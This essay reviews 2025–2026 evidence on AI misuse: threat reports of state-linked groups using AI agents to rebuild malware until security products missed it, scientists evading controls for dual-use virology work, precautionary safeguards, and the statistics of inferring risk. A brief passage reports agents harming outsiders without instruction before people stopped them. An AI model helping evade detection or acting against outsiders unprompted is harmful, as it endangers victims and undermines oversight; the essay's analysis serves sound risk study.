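Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware. Because the analysis covered only banned accounts, the figure can't show how common such misuse is among all users.

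Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

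Anthropic says single operators ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's judgement, made without a comparison group, but the thefts did concrete harm. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards.

It is harder to tell whether AI has increased the total amount of cybercrime. Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families. They judge that AI's contribution to that trend was limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. Better detection can also make attacks seem more frequent. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 cases.

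Some recorded misuse falls outside the main categories of third-party testing. Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for a rocket. The cell test-fired the rocket and asked within hours why it had failed. In April 2026 the company found a network of dating apps that claimed everyone on them was human, though their AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

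### The five biology cases

In the same September report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. One group wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, Claude drafted a grant application in about an hour on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins.

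Anthropic called the cases evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It separately checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

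Outside experts were more cautious still. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens already threaten public health somewhere, and the US military studies infectious diseases too. The researchers' use of false accounts and intermediaries might point to secret work, but Koblentz said that scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude might simply want the best tools.

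The cases also fit poorly with the tests, because nearly all the independent trials test whether AI helps novices, and the people in these cases were working scientists. Anthropic says its filters let most of the toxin research through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. In the bird flu case, the filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which by the company's own estimate gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

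### What the absence of an attack can show

Some early predictions were far more alarming than anything on record. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a few small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training, although they hadn't tested what the students could do with the internet alone. Three years later, neither Bengio and colleagues nor Anthropic's threat reports describe an AI-assisted biological attack.

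How reassuring the absence of an attack is depends on what someone predicted. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack was 2% a year before chatbots, and AI doubled it to 4%. The chance of four years without an attack would be 92% at the old rate (0.98⁴) and 85% at the new one (0.96⁴). Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that AI had doubled the risk would still think there was about a 9% chance after four years without an attack. Those four years would be much stronger evidence against a prediction of a 50% chance of an attack every year, because the chance of no attack would then have been only 6% (0.5⁴).

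Even this calculation treats all four years alike, although the most capable models have been available for only a few months and a biological project may take longer than that. Failed or abandoned attempts may never become public, and Bengio and colleagues note that data on states' use of AI is often classified. A lack of known incidents could also mean that companies' protections are working, in which case it would be a poor reason to remove them.

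Cyberattacks are common, so a lack of change in their number would be more informative than it would be for rarer events. If AI had already multiplied successful attacks by ten, somebody would probably have noticed. But victims don't always find out how an attacker got in, and an attack leaves no reliable sign that a model helped, so a moderate rise is harder to rule out than a very large one.

Loss of control is the area where a predicted kind of behaviour has since appeared in real systems. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that models at the time lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which nobody could regain control. The break-ins that summer are consistent with this conclusion because people stopped the agents, but they show that agents can harm outsiders without being told to.

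### Protections adopted under doubt

A company may strengthen its protections against biological misuse even when no test has shown its model to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's tests had not established that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would.

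OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model. It treated both as having "High" biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. All three decisions rested largely on the companies' own assessments.

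Saying that a test could not rule out a danger is a much weaker claim than saying that it found one. In the earlier example, a trial with 30% power that found nothing would leave an 8% chance of serious uplift. That would be enough reason for a company to keep protections that impose little burden, but not for a newspaper to report the danger as proven.

These decisions also partly address the campaigners' complaint about the burden of proof, because a company that adds protections unless its tests rule out a danger has accepted some of that burden. But the company still decides what counts as ruling the danger out, and it still releases the model. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the five biology cases but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires developers to assess their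 models for biological risks to national security.

A precaution like this can become permanent by default, because lifting it requires a test that could show the danger is absent. Trials of novices in laboratories have been too small and too slow to do that before the next model arrives. Anthropic has already become more cautious. In September 2026 it said that its 2025 models had clearly been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It could no longer say this of its newer models, so it restricted a wide range of biology requests on Fable 5, including some from people doing legitimate research.

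### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

The two main camps agree on more facts than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Like AISI, they think downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. The camps' factual disagreements are mostly about how much the remaining obstacles hold back someone with an AI adviser, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Larger trials and better records of attacks could narrow both disputes.

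Other disagreements would survive perfect data. A simple rule for a protection is to adopt it when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*)

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *C* is the cost of the protection, *H* is the expected harm if the danger is real, and *e* is the share of that harm the protection would prevent. Suppose the harm would be 50 times the cost and the protection would prevent half of it. It is then worth adopting if the danger is more than 4% likely. A null result from the weak trial, which leaves 8%, would justify keeping the protection, and a null result from the strong trial, which leaves 2%, would justify dropping it.

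Suppose attackers can easily switch to a downloadable model, so the protection prevents only a tenth of the harm. The danger would then have to be more than 20% likely to justify the protection, and only the positive trial in the table would be enough. This is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. Better checks on DNA orders work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if they use none.

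How burdensome a restriction is depends partly on values. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say restrictions need a stronger justification when they respond to harms that haven't happened, when they fall on people who aren't responsible for the harm, and when governments bypass normal democratic procedures to impose them. By that standard, a filter on virology questions needs much less evidence than requiring a licence for every new model. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release one of the milder measures, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

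The campaigners who want a ban count human extinction among the possible harms. If *H* is that large, almost any probability justifies almost any restriction, and no realistic test result, even from a better virology test, could change what a government should do. A government that rejects this reasoning still has to decide how much certainty to demand, and how many legitimate researchers it is willing to turn away in the meantime.
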